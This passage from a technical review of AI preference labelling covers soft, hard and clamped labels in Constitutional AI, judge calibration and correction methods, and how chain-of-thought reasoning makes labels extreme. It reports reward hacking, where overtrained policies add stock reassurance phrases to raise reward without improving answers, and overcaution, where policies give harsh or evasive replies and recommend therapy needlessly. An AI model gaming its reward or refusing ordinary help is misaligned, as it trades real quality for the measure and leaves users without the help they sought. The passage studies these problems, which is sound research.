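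A second measure doesn't separate the effects either. The researchers trained a model to predict how harmful a person would rate a conversation, from 0 to 4, and applied it to 256 responses to each of 64 provocative prompts. Both policies became less harmful by this measure as training went on.

### Harsh replies and stock reassurance

Training for too long made the policies worse in ways that a harm score might not capture. Bai and colleagues describe overtrained policies that reacted too harshly to harmful prompts, or that added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to such prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, the policy rejected the idea, explained the harm it does, and then added "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The researchers call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure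 stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In this case, the added sentences raised the policy's reward without improving its answers.

The paper doesn't link this behaviour to one type of label, and clamping did not eliminate it. In one published reply, the policy trained with clamped labels answers someone who asks whether Asians can be trusted. It condemns the stereotype at length, suggests therapy, and ends with "I'm here to support you". The paper has no matching replies from an unclamped policy, so we can't tell how much worse one would have been.

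Anthropic had also run into this problem in an earlier project with human labels. Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated answers to every remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that the policies had been over-optimised for harmlessness, which often requires only a simple refusal, and under-optimised for helpfulness. Crowdworkers had also picked the more harmful response at each step, so the comparisons contained little guidance on how to answer harmful requests well. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. The human labels were hard, which may have contributed, but the episode suggests that extreme responses have other causes too.

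The KL penalty did little to restrain the policies in either project. The Constitutional AI runs reused the earlier settings, with a penalty weight β of only 0.001, so small that Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. At that weight, even the margin for a label of 0.6 would multiply a policy's odds by about 10^176 at the optimum. In practice, the length of training limited how far the policies moved. So if the clamp helped, it was probably not by restoring a balance between the reward and the penalty.

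### Is calibration the reason?

Bai and colleagues suspect that soft labels did better because they are fairly well calibrated. They support this with earlier Anthropic work by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues on multiple-choice questions, and with a calibration plot of their own labels on the 438 test pairs. They did not test this conjecture, for instance by distorting the probabilities, retraining and checking whether the advantage disappeared.

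Anthropic's own results with written reasoning count somewhat against this explanation. Clamping moved labels near 0 and 1 to almost exactly 0.4 and 0.6. The new labels contained hardly any information about which preferences were strong. They were probably not calibrated either, because a feedback model that judges well should be right more than 60 percent of the time. They still produced better policies, so removing the extremes must have been useful in itself. Soft labels from immediate verdicts are also less extreme than hard ones, and that alone could explain part or even most of their advantage. The researchers could have tested this by moving the hard labels to 0.4 and 0.6 in the setting without reasoning and comparing them with soft labels, but they report no such run.

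Hard labels from people had caused less trouble in the earlier project, where reward models typically learned from them in a single pass through the data. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on helpfulness alone predicted crowdworkers' choices with very well-calibrated probabilities, and that those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. Inflated margins would have made both kinds of model overconfident.

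Disagreement among people may explain this. On a sample of about 320 pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time. Labels from many people who often disagree behave a little like sampled labels, and their average retains some of the strength of the preference. A single feedback model that always picks the response it rates higher produces less disagreement, although choosing a principle at random for each pair restores some of it. If so, the 2022 result is a reason to be wary of hard labels from one consistent judge, while hard labels from a crowd may be much less harmful.

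### All three labels in one study

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) used soft, hard and clamped labels side by side in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, so Anthropic did not adopt soft labels as a rule after 2022. The researchers tested whether a feedback model needs detailed principles or can work from variations on "do what's best for humanity". They trained three 175-billion-parameter policies for 500 steps each, from the same starting model and on the same prompts, but with different reward models. Each reward model learned from 97,706 AI-labelled comparisons, and two of them also learned from an equal number of human helpfulness comparisons.

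| AI labels | Principles | Human helpfulness labels | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Good for humanity | No | Increasingly evasive after about 250 steps |
| Hard | Good for humanity | Yes | As helpful as the clamped policy and nearly as harmless |
| Clamped to 0.4–0.6, after written reasoning | The original 16 | Yes | Served as the point of comparison |

The study cannot rank soft and hard labels, because the policies differed in more than the type of label. Hard labels did better than soft ones in the table, the reverse of the earlier finding, but the policy with soft labels was also the only one whose reward model had no human judgements of helpfulness. Kundu and colleagues believe that this is why it became evasive. The study does include a policy that did well with crowdworkers after training with hard AI labels, and another that was overtrained despite soft labels.

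Kundu and colleagues chose their labels more for convenience than because of new evidence. They used hard AI labels in one reward model because the human labels alongside them were hard. In another, they clamped the AI labels to stay close to the original method, "since that led to better and more robust behavior" the first time. The second model also learned from hard human labels, so matching the two kinds was evidently not strictly necessary.

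Kundu and colleagues also suggest that averaging the feedback model's verdicts under all the principles, instead of choosing one principle at random for each pair, might give better training data. The average would fall between 0 and 1 wherever the principles led to different choices. With the nine principles about the good of humanity, this would take nine judgements per pair, and the researchers left it for later work because of the computation it would require.

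## Can the feedback model's probabilities be trusted, and can they be corrected?

Bai and colleagues suspected that soft labels did better because they were fairly well calibrated. But calibration is always measured against some outcome, and for a preference label that outcome could be a correct answer, one person's choice, or the share of people who prefer response A.

### What should the label match?

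Suppose a user asks how to split a restaurant bill. Response A gives the right amount in one line. Response B is friendlier and explains each step, but it contains an arithmetic mistake. Of 100 people who read both, 35 prefer A and 65 prefer B, mostly because they miss the mistake. The same pair then has three different targets:

| Outcome to match | Label for A | Target margin |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 1 | Grows without limit |
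| The choice of one person who preferred B | 0 | Falls without limit |
| The share of people who prefer A | 0.35 | −0.62 |

If 35 percent of people prefer response A, a randomly chosen person will vote for A with a probability of 35 percent, so predicting that person's vote amounts to predicting the share. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to train judges on single votes. The judge states a probability and receives a reward of 1 minus its Brier score on the recorded vote, which gives it the highest expected reward when it states the true share. A developer therefore needs only one vote per pair, provided there are many pairs.

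This works only if the voters are typical of the people the developer cares about. A colleague who checks the arithmetic might choose A 95 percent of the time, and a feedback model calibrated to her choices should output 0.95 for this pair, not 0.35.

Calibrating a feedback model to majority votes causes a different problem, because it turns a mild preference into a certain one. If 60 of 100 people prefer A, the majority label is 1, and a calibrated model that predicts this label with certainty outputs 1 rather than 0.6. This defeats much of the purpose of a soft label, which is to show how strong the preference is.

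Even perfect calibration to individual votes doesn't guarantee useful labels. If 90 percent of people prefer A in 50 pairs and 40 percent prefer A in another 50, a feedback model that outputs 0.65 for every pair is perfectly calibrated, since A gets 65 percent of the votes overall. But its labels set a target margin of 0.62 for every pair, when the right margins are 2.20 for the first 50 and −0.41 for the rest.

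When the target is a correct answer, soft labels approach hard ones as feedback models improve, because a better model more often assigns high probability to the correct response. But when the target is the share of people who prefer one response, a contested pair should keep a label near 0.5 however good the model gets. Soft labels for mathematics therefore mostly reflect the model's uncertainty, while those for tone or style can also reflect real disagreement among people.

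### The evidence from 2022

The early results were encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's pretrained models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. They showed each model the lettered options and read off the probability it assigned to each letter, much as Bai and colleagues later did with pairs of responses. The largest models were well calibrated, even on tasks that were difficult for them. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and also improved when the prompt included solved examples.

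When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the models became less accurate and much worse calibrated. A comparison of two lettered responses is close to the original format, which worked well. But the questions had correct answers, so the results are only weak evidence about calibration to people's preferences.

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly examined a model trained with RLHF, and its probabilities appeared badly miscalibrated. They weren't surprised, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on whatever earns the most reward. Dividing the model's log-odds by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. At that temperature, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86 and 0.9 becomes 0.71. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

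A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 70B's token probabilities too. This matters for judging because most feedback models today are chat models with some training of this kind. Anthropic's soft labels came from a pretrained model, and the evidence on the calibration of pretrained models was much more favourable.

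Bai and colleagues also checked calibration on their own comparison questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They had written 221 of the questions for an earlier paper, and added 217 harder ones that mostly tested subtle kinds of harm. Some of the new questions compared an evasive response with a harmless and helpful one, with the evasive response ranked lower. Bai and colleagues plotted the 52-billion-parameter feedback model's probabilities against how often it was right, and described the result as "reasonably well-calibrated".

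The plot is limited evidence of calibration. Bai and colleagues give no calibration error, and the plot covers at most 438 pairs. Ten equal groups would have about 44 pairs each, so if a group's true accuracy were 70 percent, its measured accuracy would typically vary by about 7 points by chance. Accuracy was also judged against the ranking that Anthropic's researchers chose when they wrote the pairs. In the training pairs, however, both responses came from the same fairly harmless model, and no one had designed one to be better. A feedback model could therefore be well calibrated on the test pairs and still overconfident on these closer comparisons.

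### How well calibrated are newer judges?

Studies of newer judges are much less encouraging. In the full results for the 490 pairs in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the judge, probably GPT-5, made errors at almost every level of confidence. The response counted as correct in each pair appears to be the one with the higher reference score from an earlier evaluation, not one chosen by a direct human vote.

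| Probability for A | Token probabilities: average | A won | Stated probabilities: average | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.88 | 76% |

The average errors of 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones count every bin equally, however many probabilities it contains. This probably makes the token probabilities look more accurate than they are, because most of them fell in the two outer bins, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37.

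The stated probabilities barely predicted the winner between 0.2 and 0.8. A won less often when the judge gave it a probability of about 0.69 than when the judge gave it about 0.43. Only the outer bins clearly separated likely winners from likely losers. A reward model trained on these labels would therefore learn differences in preference strength that the outcomes don't support.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han et al., 2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one response is correct and the other is subtly wrong. Each model chose a response and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The expected calibration error (ECE) was about 12 percentage points for the best two models (Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1), 26 for GPT-4.1, 39 for GPT-4o and 74 for the small Mistral-Nemo model.

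These differences mostly reflect accuracy, because the models' stated confidence seems to have varied little. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding its accuracy to its ECE gives its average confidence. For 13 of the 14 models, this sum lies between 82 and 95 percent, although their accuracies range from 20 to 77 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception, with a sum of 70 percent. On this benchmark, a stated confidence of 90 percent is very weak evidence of a judge's accuracy.

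The calibration errors may look worse than they would if each pair were judged once. Several models scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two responses. The paper doesn't explain this, but a verdict probably counted as correct only if it stayed the same when the responses were reversed. JudgeBench's original evaluation judges every pair in both orders, and Li and colleagues quote its GPT-4o result as 50.9 percent, close to the 49.7 percent here. Under that rule, a judge that merely favours one position counts as wrong, and averaging its probabilities over both orders would already have reduced its confidence.

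Token probabilities had a higher ECE than stated confidence for six of the eight models tested both ways in the paper. Asking the same question ten times and counting the votes didn't help much either. For Claude Sonnet 4, the vote share had an ECE of 35 points, compared with 18 for stated confidence. If a model nearly always repeats the same mistake, the wrong answer will get nearly all the votes.

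The best-calibrated measure also depends on the judge and the task. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested judges on pairs with a correct answer and on pairs labelled by human preference. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, stated confidence was better calibrated than repeated votes on correctness (an ECE of 0.108 against 0.137), but much worse on preferences (0.194 against 0.065). The two sets of pairs also used different questions, so the change in target may not be the only cause. Still, a method that works for checking mathematics may be a poor choice for labelling preferences.

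All the judges in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

### What an exaggerated label costs

In the top bin of the table for 490 pairs, a label of 0.98 sets a target margin of 3.89. If A really wins 61 percent of the time, the margin should be 0.45. In that case the label favors the right response, but its expected Brier score is 0.375, which is worse than the 0.25 for a label of 0.5, which expresses no preference.

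If the exaggeration inflates every margin equally, a stronger KL penalty can cancel it. This doesn't work if the reward model also learns from other labels, as it did in Constitutional AI, where the size of the margins affected how the reward model traded harmlessness against helpfulness.

Suppose that people prefer response A to B for helpfulness 80 percent of the time, a margin of 1.39, and prefer B to A for harmlessness 61 percent of the time, a margin of 0.45. If the two qualities simply add, A should score about 0.9 higher. But if the feedback model labels the harmlessness preference 0.98, its margin becomes 3.89 and B scores 2.5 higher. Because of the exaggerated label, the policy learns to write B instead of A, even though the feedback model was right that B is more harmless.

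### Five ways to correct the probabilities

Corrections differ in how much labelled data they need, what access to the model they require, and whether they can change which response wins.

| Correction | Labelled data | Access needed | Can it change the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | A few hundred pairs | Token probabilities | No |
| Platt scaling | A few hundred pairs | Token probabilities | Yes, if the preference is weak |
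| Stated probability | None | Text only | Yes |
| Probe on hidden states | Thousands of verdicts | The model's internal activations | Yes, if it rates the verdict more likely wrong than right |
| Training the judge on votes | Thousands to tens of thousands of votes | The model's weights | Yes |

**Temperature scaling** adjusts how extreme the probabilities are. The developer collects pairs with known outcomes and records the feedback model's probability for each. A formula then converts each probability p into log-odds, divides them by a temperature T and converts the result back:

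corrected p = σ(log(p / (1 − p)) / T).

The developer picks the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled pairs and uses it for all new labels. A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from 0.5.

To turn 0.98 into 0.61, T must be 3.89 / 0.45, or about 8.7. The method needs little data because it fits only one number. With 400 labelled pairs near 0.98, uncertainty in the win rate would leave T between about 7 and 11.

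Dividing by a positive number never changes the sign of the log-odds, so the same response always wins. This remains true if the developer scales the readings from both orders separately and then averages them. Li and colleagues tested the method on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.129 to 0.083 and left its agreement with the majority at exactly 80.7 percent. (The "people" in this test were ten responses per pair from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered as a variety of personas, so the target was another model's idea of human disagreement.)

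Temperature scaling is less useful for reward models than one might expect from these figures. It divides every target margin by the same number, which has the same effect on the policy as a larger penalty weight β. It is therefore most useful when a reward model is trained on labels from several sources and only some of those sources are overconfident.

**Platt scaling**, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, adds a constant to the log-odds:

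corrected p = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b).

The number a has the same effect as 1 / T, and b shifts all the predictions towards A or B. The developer fits both to labelled pairs, again by minimising the log loss. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* similarly applies a logistic curve to differences between scores.

The 490 pairs show why a shift may be necessary. A temperature of 8.7 corrects the top bin but raises the bottom bin's 0.03 to 0.40, whereas A won only 31 percent of those pairs. A curve through both bins has a = 0.17 and b = −0.21, and the negative b corrects a tendency to favour A. A proper fit would use every pair rather than two averages, but the middle bins probably contain few pairs.

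With these values, a probability of 0.78 becomes 0.5, so A loses any pair in which the feedback model gave it between 0.5 and 0.78. This change is plausible, because A won only 36 percent of the pairs in the bin between 0.6 and 0.8. But if the model favours A because of its position, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels the shift, so Platt scaling can no longer change the winner.

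**Asking for a probability** requires only a change to the prompt. Software extracts the number from the feedback model's reply to a question such as "What is the probability that A is better than B?" This number is in effect a new judgement, and it may favour a different response from the one with the higher token probability.

The early evidence for this approach came from factual questions. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, GPT-4's ECE on a set of science questions was 0.219 when the researchers estimated its confidence by sampling ten answers. It was 0.201 when GPT-4 stated a probability for a single answer, but only 0.056 when it listed four possible answers with a probability for each. A comparison of two responses has no list of alternatives like this, so feedback models may gain less from being asked to state probabilities.

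In the test by Li and colleagues, asking the model for a probability slightly improved calibration but reduced accuracy. Gemma 2's ECE fell from 0.129 to 0.118, but its agreement with the majority fell from 80.7 to 77.7 percent. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, agreement fell from 73.8 to 67.2 percent. These are large losses of accuracy for a small gain in calibration. Asking for a probability makes the most sense when a commercial service doesn't provide token probabilities.

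**Probes** use the model's internal state instead of its output. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. A probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Radharapu and colleagues had judges reason in writing and choose a response, then saved the hidden state at the last token. Without changing the judges, they fitted the probe's weights to predict whether the verdict was right, using the Brier score as the loss. They found that layers near the middle of the model worked best.

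A probe estimates the probability that the judge's verdict is right, and a developer can convert that estimate into a label. If the judge chose B and the probe gives 0.7, the label for A is 0.3. If the probe gives the verdict less than 0.5, the label favours the response the judge rejected. These judges reason before answering, which tends to push their token probabilities to 0 or 1, so a probe could provide graded labels when the token probabilities no longer do.

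The researchers drew their training data from about 22,900 pairs with known outcomes. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe reduced the ECE from 0.131 for stated confidence to 0.025 on questions that have a correct answer, and from 0.121 to 0.047 on human preferences. On JudgeBench, which they did not use to train the probe, the ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.077.

On RewardBench, however, the probes were worse calibrated than stated confidence for all six judges of the standard design. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained specifically to judge, the ECE was 0.007 with stated confidence and 0.190 with the probe. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes giving cautious estimates on an easier benchmark, where judgments with near-certain stated confidence are usually right. Kadavath and colleagues had found something similar when they trained a model to predict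 whether it could answer a question. It was very well calibrated on the trivia questions it had trained on, but often badly calibrated, and mostly underconfident, on other tasks.

The probes were also poor at identifying individual mistakes. On JudgeBench, they gave a randomly chosen correct verdict a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one between 52 and 71 percent of the time, compared with 47 to 69 percent for stated confidence and 50 percent for guessing. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from setting the average confidence correctly, and little came from distinguishing correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Soft labels with this flaw would be less extreme, but they would still give similar margins to many right and wrong preferences.

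**Training the judge on votes** can improve both its probabilities and its choices. Li and colleagues trained Gemma 2 with the reward for single votes, using 50,000 prompts with one vote each. Its agreement with the majority rose from 80.7 to 87.1 percent, and the average squared gap between its probability and the share of votes fell from 0.116 to 0.076. Using the same number of votes on 5,000 prompts, with ten votes each, gave smaller gains, but the training method also differed. In both cases the votes came from Gemini's personas, so Gemma may partly have learned to imitate Gemini. In a separate test, the trained model agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 73 percent of pairs, but that test did not measure its calibration to people.

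### What rescaling cannot repair

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the confidence values, so it can only work well if higher confidence means a higher chance of being right. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-4's verdicts by confidence and found that agreement with human choices didn't always rise with confidence. The same happened when they averaged GPT-4's probabilities over several prompts, each with example choices from a different simulated annotator.

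To fix this, they train a small neural network on the judge's probabilities under many such prompts, so that it gives higher confidence to verdicts that match human choices than to those that don't. They report that this ranks verdicts better than the usual measures of confidence. But the training rewards only the order of the confidence values, so a value of 0.8 need not mean 80 percent agreement with human choices. To turn these values into soft labels, a developer would still have to fit a curve to labelled outcomes, as in Platt scaling.

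A correction fitted on one set of pairs can also fail on another. The 70-billion-parameter Llama judge's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.045 on RewardBench and 0.145 on JudgeBench, so a correction strong enough for JudgeBench would probably make the same judge underconfident on RewardBench. The labelled pairs used to fit the correction should therefore resemble those the feedback model will judge in training. For a method like Constitutional AI, these would be pairs of responses sampled from the starting policy and labelled by the people or experts whose preferences the AI labels should represent. A few hundred of these would probably be more useful for setting a temperature than thousands of pairs from a public benchmark.

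## Why does chain-of-thought reasoning push labels to 0 or 1, and what does clamping change?

Temperature scaling and similar corrections rely on differences between pairs, such as a probability of 0.6 for one and 0.95 for another. When a feedback model writes a chain of thought before it answers, most of these differences disappear and nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1. Anthropic's remedy, clamping, is much cruder than a fitted correction.

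### The answer repeats the reasoning

When a feedback model answers immediately, the text before its answer contains only the question and the two responses, so the probability of "A" depends on how the responses compare. If the model first writes a chain of thought that ends "so response B is better", it needs to do little more than copy that conclusion, and "B" gets a probability near 1 even if the comparison was close.

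The more useful probability is an average over all the chains the model might have written. If it writes chain c with probability P(c) and then answers A with probability P(A | c), it ends up choosing A with probability

P(A) = sum over all chains of P(c) × P(A | c).

*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) derives a training method for judges from the same idea, treating the chain of thought as a hidden variable behind the preference.

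If three out of four chains favour A and the answer follows the chain 99 percent of the time, the average probability of A is 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.745, which sets a target margin of about 1.07. But software that reads the answer token's probability after a single chain gets either 0.99 or 0.01, with a target margin of 4.6 or −4.6. The verdict, coded as 1 for A and 0 for B, has a total variance of 0.190. The choice of chain accounts for 0.180 of this and the answer token for 0.010, so the token's probability after one chain captures only about 5 percent of the model's uncertainty.

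A label from one randomly sampled chain therefore behaves much like a sampled label. It favours A about three times in four, and the average over many similar pairs approaches 0.745. At temperature 0, the model writes the same chain every time, so the label is as repeatable as a thresholded one. It may still differ from the verdict most chains reach, because choosing the most likely word at each step can produce a chain that reaches the other verdict.

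Lee and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which gives two chains per pair. In the example, both chains lead to A 56 percent of the time, they lead to different answers 38 percent of the time, and both lead to B 6 percent of the time. Averaging the two labels gives about 0.99, 0.5 or 0.01 respectively, which is a crude soft label.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) measured how closely a fact-checking judge's answer follows its reasoning. The judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, read the evidence about a claim, wrote its reasoning and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. Over 279 responses, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998.

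Those probabilities greatly overstate how stable the verdicts were. Xu also ran the same model on a different serving system, with the same prompts and always taking the most likely token, and 62 of the 279 verdicts differed. The paper doesn't trace the cause, but small numerical differences may have changed an early word of the reasoning and so the conclusion. This is one model on one fact-checking task, but it shows that the answer token's probability can leave out much of the uncertainty in a verdict.

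The reasoning may still contain doubts that the final probability doesn't reflect. In another of Xu's tests, judges listed the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. On claims marked in the dataset as having conflicting evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra chose one side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 chose one side 33 times and had listed evidence for the other side in 23 of those cases.

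### How much does reasoning cost a preference judge?

Wang and colleagues measured the loss of spread in models that judge preferences. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which specialises in judging. Each judge gave its verdict either immediately or after a short explanation. The judges scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 9, scored two responses in one prompt, or named the better of two. The last method, pairwise ranking, is closest to what a feedback model does in RLAIF.

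The researchers used RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs, and MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with human comparisons of the answers. They measured accuracy on MT-Bench using only the 1,132 pairs on which all the human judges agreed. The table shows how pairwise ranking changed when the model judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Spread is the average standard deviation of the verdict, which would be 0.5 for an even split between the two responses.

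| Judge and benchmark | Spread | Accuracy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.065 → 0.002 | 90.5% → 88.6% | 0.077 → 0.094 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.114 → 0.012 | 85.9% → 87.3% | 0.101 → 0.136 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.318 → 0.215 | 68.6% → 74.2% | 0.214 → 0.187 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.331 → 0.186 | 76.5% → 80.0% | 0.135 → 0.126 |

Reasoning reduced the spread for both judges in every combination of task and benchmark, but by different amounts. GPT-4o lost nearly all of its spread, which was already small. If every pair had the same probability, a spread of 0.065 would correspond to a probability of 0.996, so a chat model's immediate verdicts can be almost as extreme as its verdicts after reasoning. Llama kept more than half of its spread, perhaps because its short explanations did not always make clear which response was better. The worked examples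 in Anthropic's prompt, by contrast, contained an explicit sentence naming the winner.

GPT-4o's results on MT-Bench show most clearly that accuracy can improve while label quality gets worse. With reasoning, GPT-4o picked the better response more often, but its squared error rose by about a third. The squared error compares the judge's probability with the average human vote on all 1,814 pairs, including those on which people disagreed. On those pairs, a near-certain verdict has a large error whichever response it favours.

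However, GPT-4o's spread only weakly indicated which pairs people disagreed on. Across 961 pairs with several human judgments, its correlation with human disagreement was 0.27 without reasoning and 0.19 with it. Llama's spread had essentially no correlation with human disagreement in pairwise ranking. Reasoning thus removed some of the little information that the spread gave about contested pairs.

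Reasoning also shrinks the advantage of averaging over all possible answers instead of using the most likely one, because a distribution concentrated on one answer has nearly the same mean and mode. In GPT-4o's pairwise rankings on RewardBench, averaging improved accuracy by 0.8 percentage points without reasoning and 0.2 with it.

When the researchers used each judge's mean score, leaving out the explanation gave higher accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. When Llama scored each response separately, leaving out the explanation raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 72.7 to 79.3 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to the judge keeping uncertainty that it would lose by committing to one line of reasoning.

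That result doesn't hold when small models pick the better response, which is the task that matters most for preference labels. All three models were more accurate with reasoning on both benchmarks. Without it, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4 to 33.4 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Reasoning can improve a weak judge's verdict more than the loss of spread harms it, as Llama's lower squared errors also suggest. Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt per task and didn't average over many chains or train a policy.

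Lee and colleagues found smaller gains from chain-of-thought reasoning in the large version of PaLM 2. With brief instructions, reasoning raised the model's agreement with human choices by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. With detailed instructions, the gains were 0.6 points or less. The best result on harmlessness, 72.1 percent, came from two worked examples and no written reasoning. With a strong feedback model, reasoning may therefore remove most of the soft-label information while improving the choices only slightly. Bai and colleagues had more reason to accept that loss, because reasoning made their larger models significantly more accurate on their test questions.

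### What clamping does to the margins

Clamping labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 caps the target margin at 0.405, while clamping them to between 0.2 and 0.8 caps it at 1.386. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the starting odds by at most 58 with the narrower range and about 1.05 million with the wider one. With an unclamped label of 0.99, it would multiply them by about 9 × 10^19.

When almost every probability is close to 0 or 1, clamping them to between 0.4 and 0.6 gives nearly the same labels as label smoothing with ε = 0.4. The clamped labels imply that every verdict has about a 40 percent chance of being wrong. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* similarly describes label noise as a fixed probability that a hard label flips. If response A is always better but 40 percent of the labels flip, the labels average 0.6.

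A single clamped label gives almost no information about the strength of a preference, but the average label over a group of similar pairs can. If a share s of the verdicts favours A, the clamped labels average 0.4 + 0.2s. When s is 0.75, the average is 0.55 and the target margin is 0.20. The table gives target margins for a reward model that cannot distinguish between the pairs.

| Verdicts for A | Unclamped (labels of 0 and 1) | Limits 0.2 and 0.8 | Limits 0.4 and 0.6 |
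|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 100% | No limit | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Clamping preserves the order of the margins but shrinks larger ones by a greater factor. The narrow limits divide the margin by about 5 when 55 percent of the verdicts favour A, and by nearly 7 when 90 percent do. When the verdicts are unanimous, the limits reduce an infinite margin to 0.41.

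A reward model large enough to fit each pair separately would lose this information about strength, because its target for every pair would be either 0.405 or −0.405. Clamping would still limit the damage from a chain that reached the wrong conclusion. A wrong label of 0.01 has a target margin of −4.6, and raising the label to 0.4 changes the margin to −0.405, which makes the error about 11 times smaller.

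Clamping limits the labels but not, directly, the reward model's scores. Suppose the reward model learns to score A 0.405 above B, and B 0.405 above C. It then scores A 0.81 above C, which corresponds to a 0.69 probability that A is preferred. During reinforcement learning, the policy can also write responses unlike any in the training pairs, and their scores can be even further apart. Clamping may therefore reduce extreme behaviour without preventing it.

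### Why might clamping have helped?

Bai and colleagues reported that clamping improved their policies, but they did not isolate the reason. The explanations below are inferences from their set-up and from other experiments.

Clamping may have corrected the feedback model's confidence. If every verdict must have the same confidence, the best value is the share of verdicts that are correct. Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2 agreed with about 70 percent of the human choices in Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. For a judge that accurate, the best label for the response it prefers would be 0.7. Labels of 0.6 and 0.8 would have log losses of 0.632 and 0.639, well below the 1.39 for a label of 0.99.

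Going by these figures, the wider clamp should have brought nearly all the benefit, but Bai and colleagues found that it helped only slightly and that the narrower one helped further. This may be because their feedback model compared responses from a policy that was already fairly harmless. If it agreed with people on about 60 percent of those more closely matched pairs, then 0.6 was the right label and 0.8 was still too confident, which would fit the reported results better. On the researchers' own test pairs, 0.6 was probably too low for a model this accurate.

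Clamping may also have helped by making rewards smaller. Smaller rewards let the KL penalty hold the policy closer to its starting point, but Anthropic's penalty was so weak that this probably mattered little. They can also slow training, because in many reinforcement learning methods the size of each update depends on how far a response's reward is from the average. Bai and colleagues saw harsh replies and stock reassurance in overtrained policies, so slower training alone might have improved the responses.

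Reward normalisation would undo a uniform reduction in the rewards. Some training programs divide rewards by their standard deviation, which turns rewards of 2 and −2, or of 0.4 and −0.4, into 1 and −1. If Anthropic's program did this, the compression could have mattered only by shrinking some rewards more than others. That might still be useful, because it limits the extra reward for features that the feedback model prefers every time.

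Clamping also gives the AI labels less weight relative to the human helpfulness labels, which were hard. At a margin of 0, the size of the loss's slope is 0.5 for a hard human label, 0.49 for an AI label of 0.99 and 0.1 for an AI label clamped to 0.6. AI labels made up 57 percent of the data. If training weighted all pairs equally, clamping reduced their share of the total slope at the start of training from 57 percent to 21 percent.

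The imbalance changes as training continues. Once the margin on an AI-labelled pair exceeds 0.405, a clamped label favouring the same response pulls the margin back down, while a hard human label keeps pushing the margin on its own pair up. The reward model should therefore come to give relatively more weight to helpfulness. Normalising the rewards cannot cancel this effect, because it scales all scores by the same factor.

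A shift in favour of helpfulness would fit Anthropic's earlier experience, in which adding helpfulness prompts partly fixed exaggerated answers to sensitive questions. The finished policies don't clearly support this, because crowdworkers found the policy trained with clamped labels slightly less helpful than the one trained with soft labels. But the policies also differed in whether the feedback model used chain-of-thought reasoning, so clamping may not explain the difference in helpfulness.

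Counting every clamped comparison five times could help separate these explanations, because it would roughly restore the initial balance with the human labels. If clamping then no longer helped, its earlier benefit probably came from the smaller weight rather than from better confidence.

### Alternatives to clamping

Clamping needs only one chain per pair and no labelled data, but other methods can keep more information about the strength of each preference.

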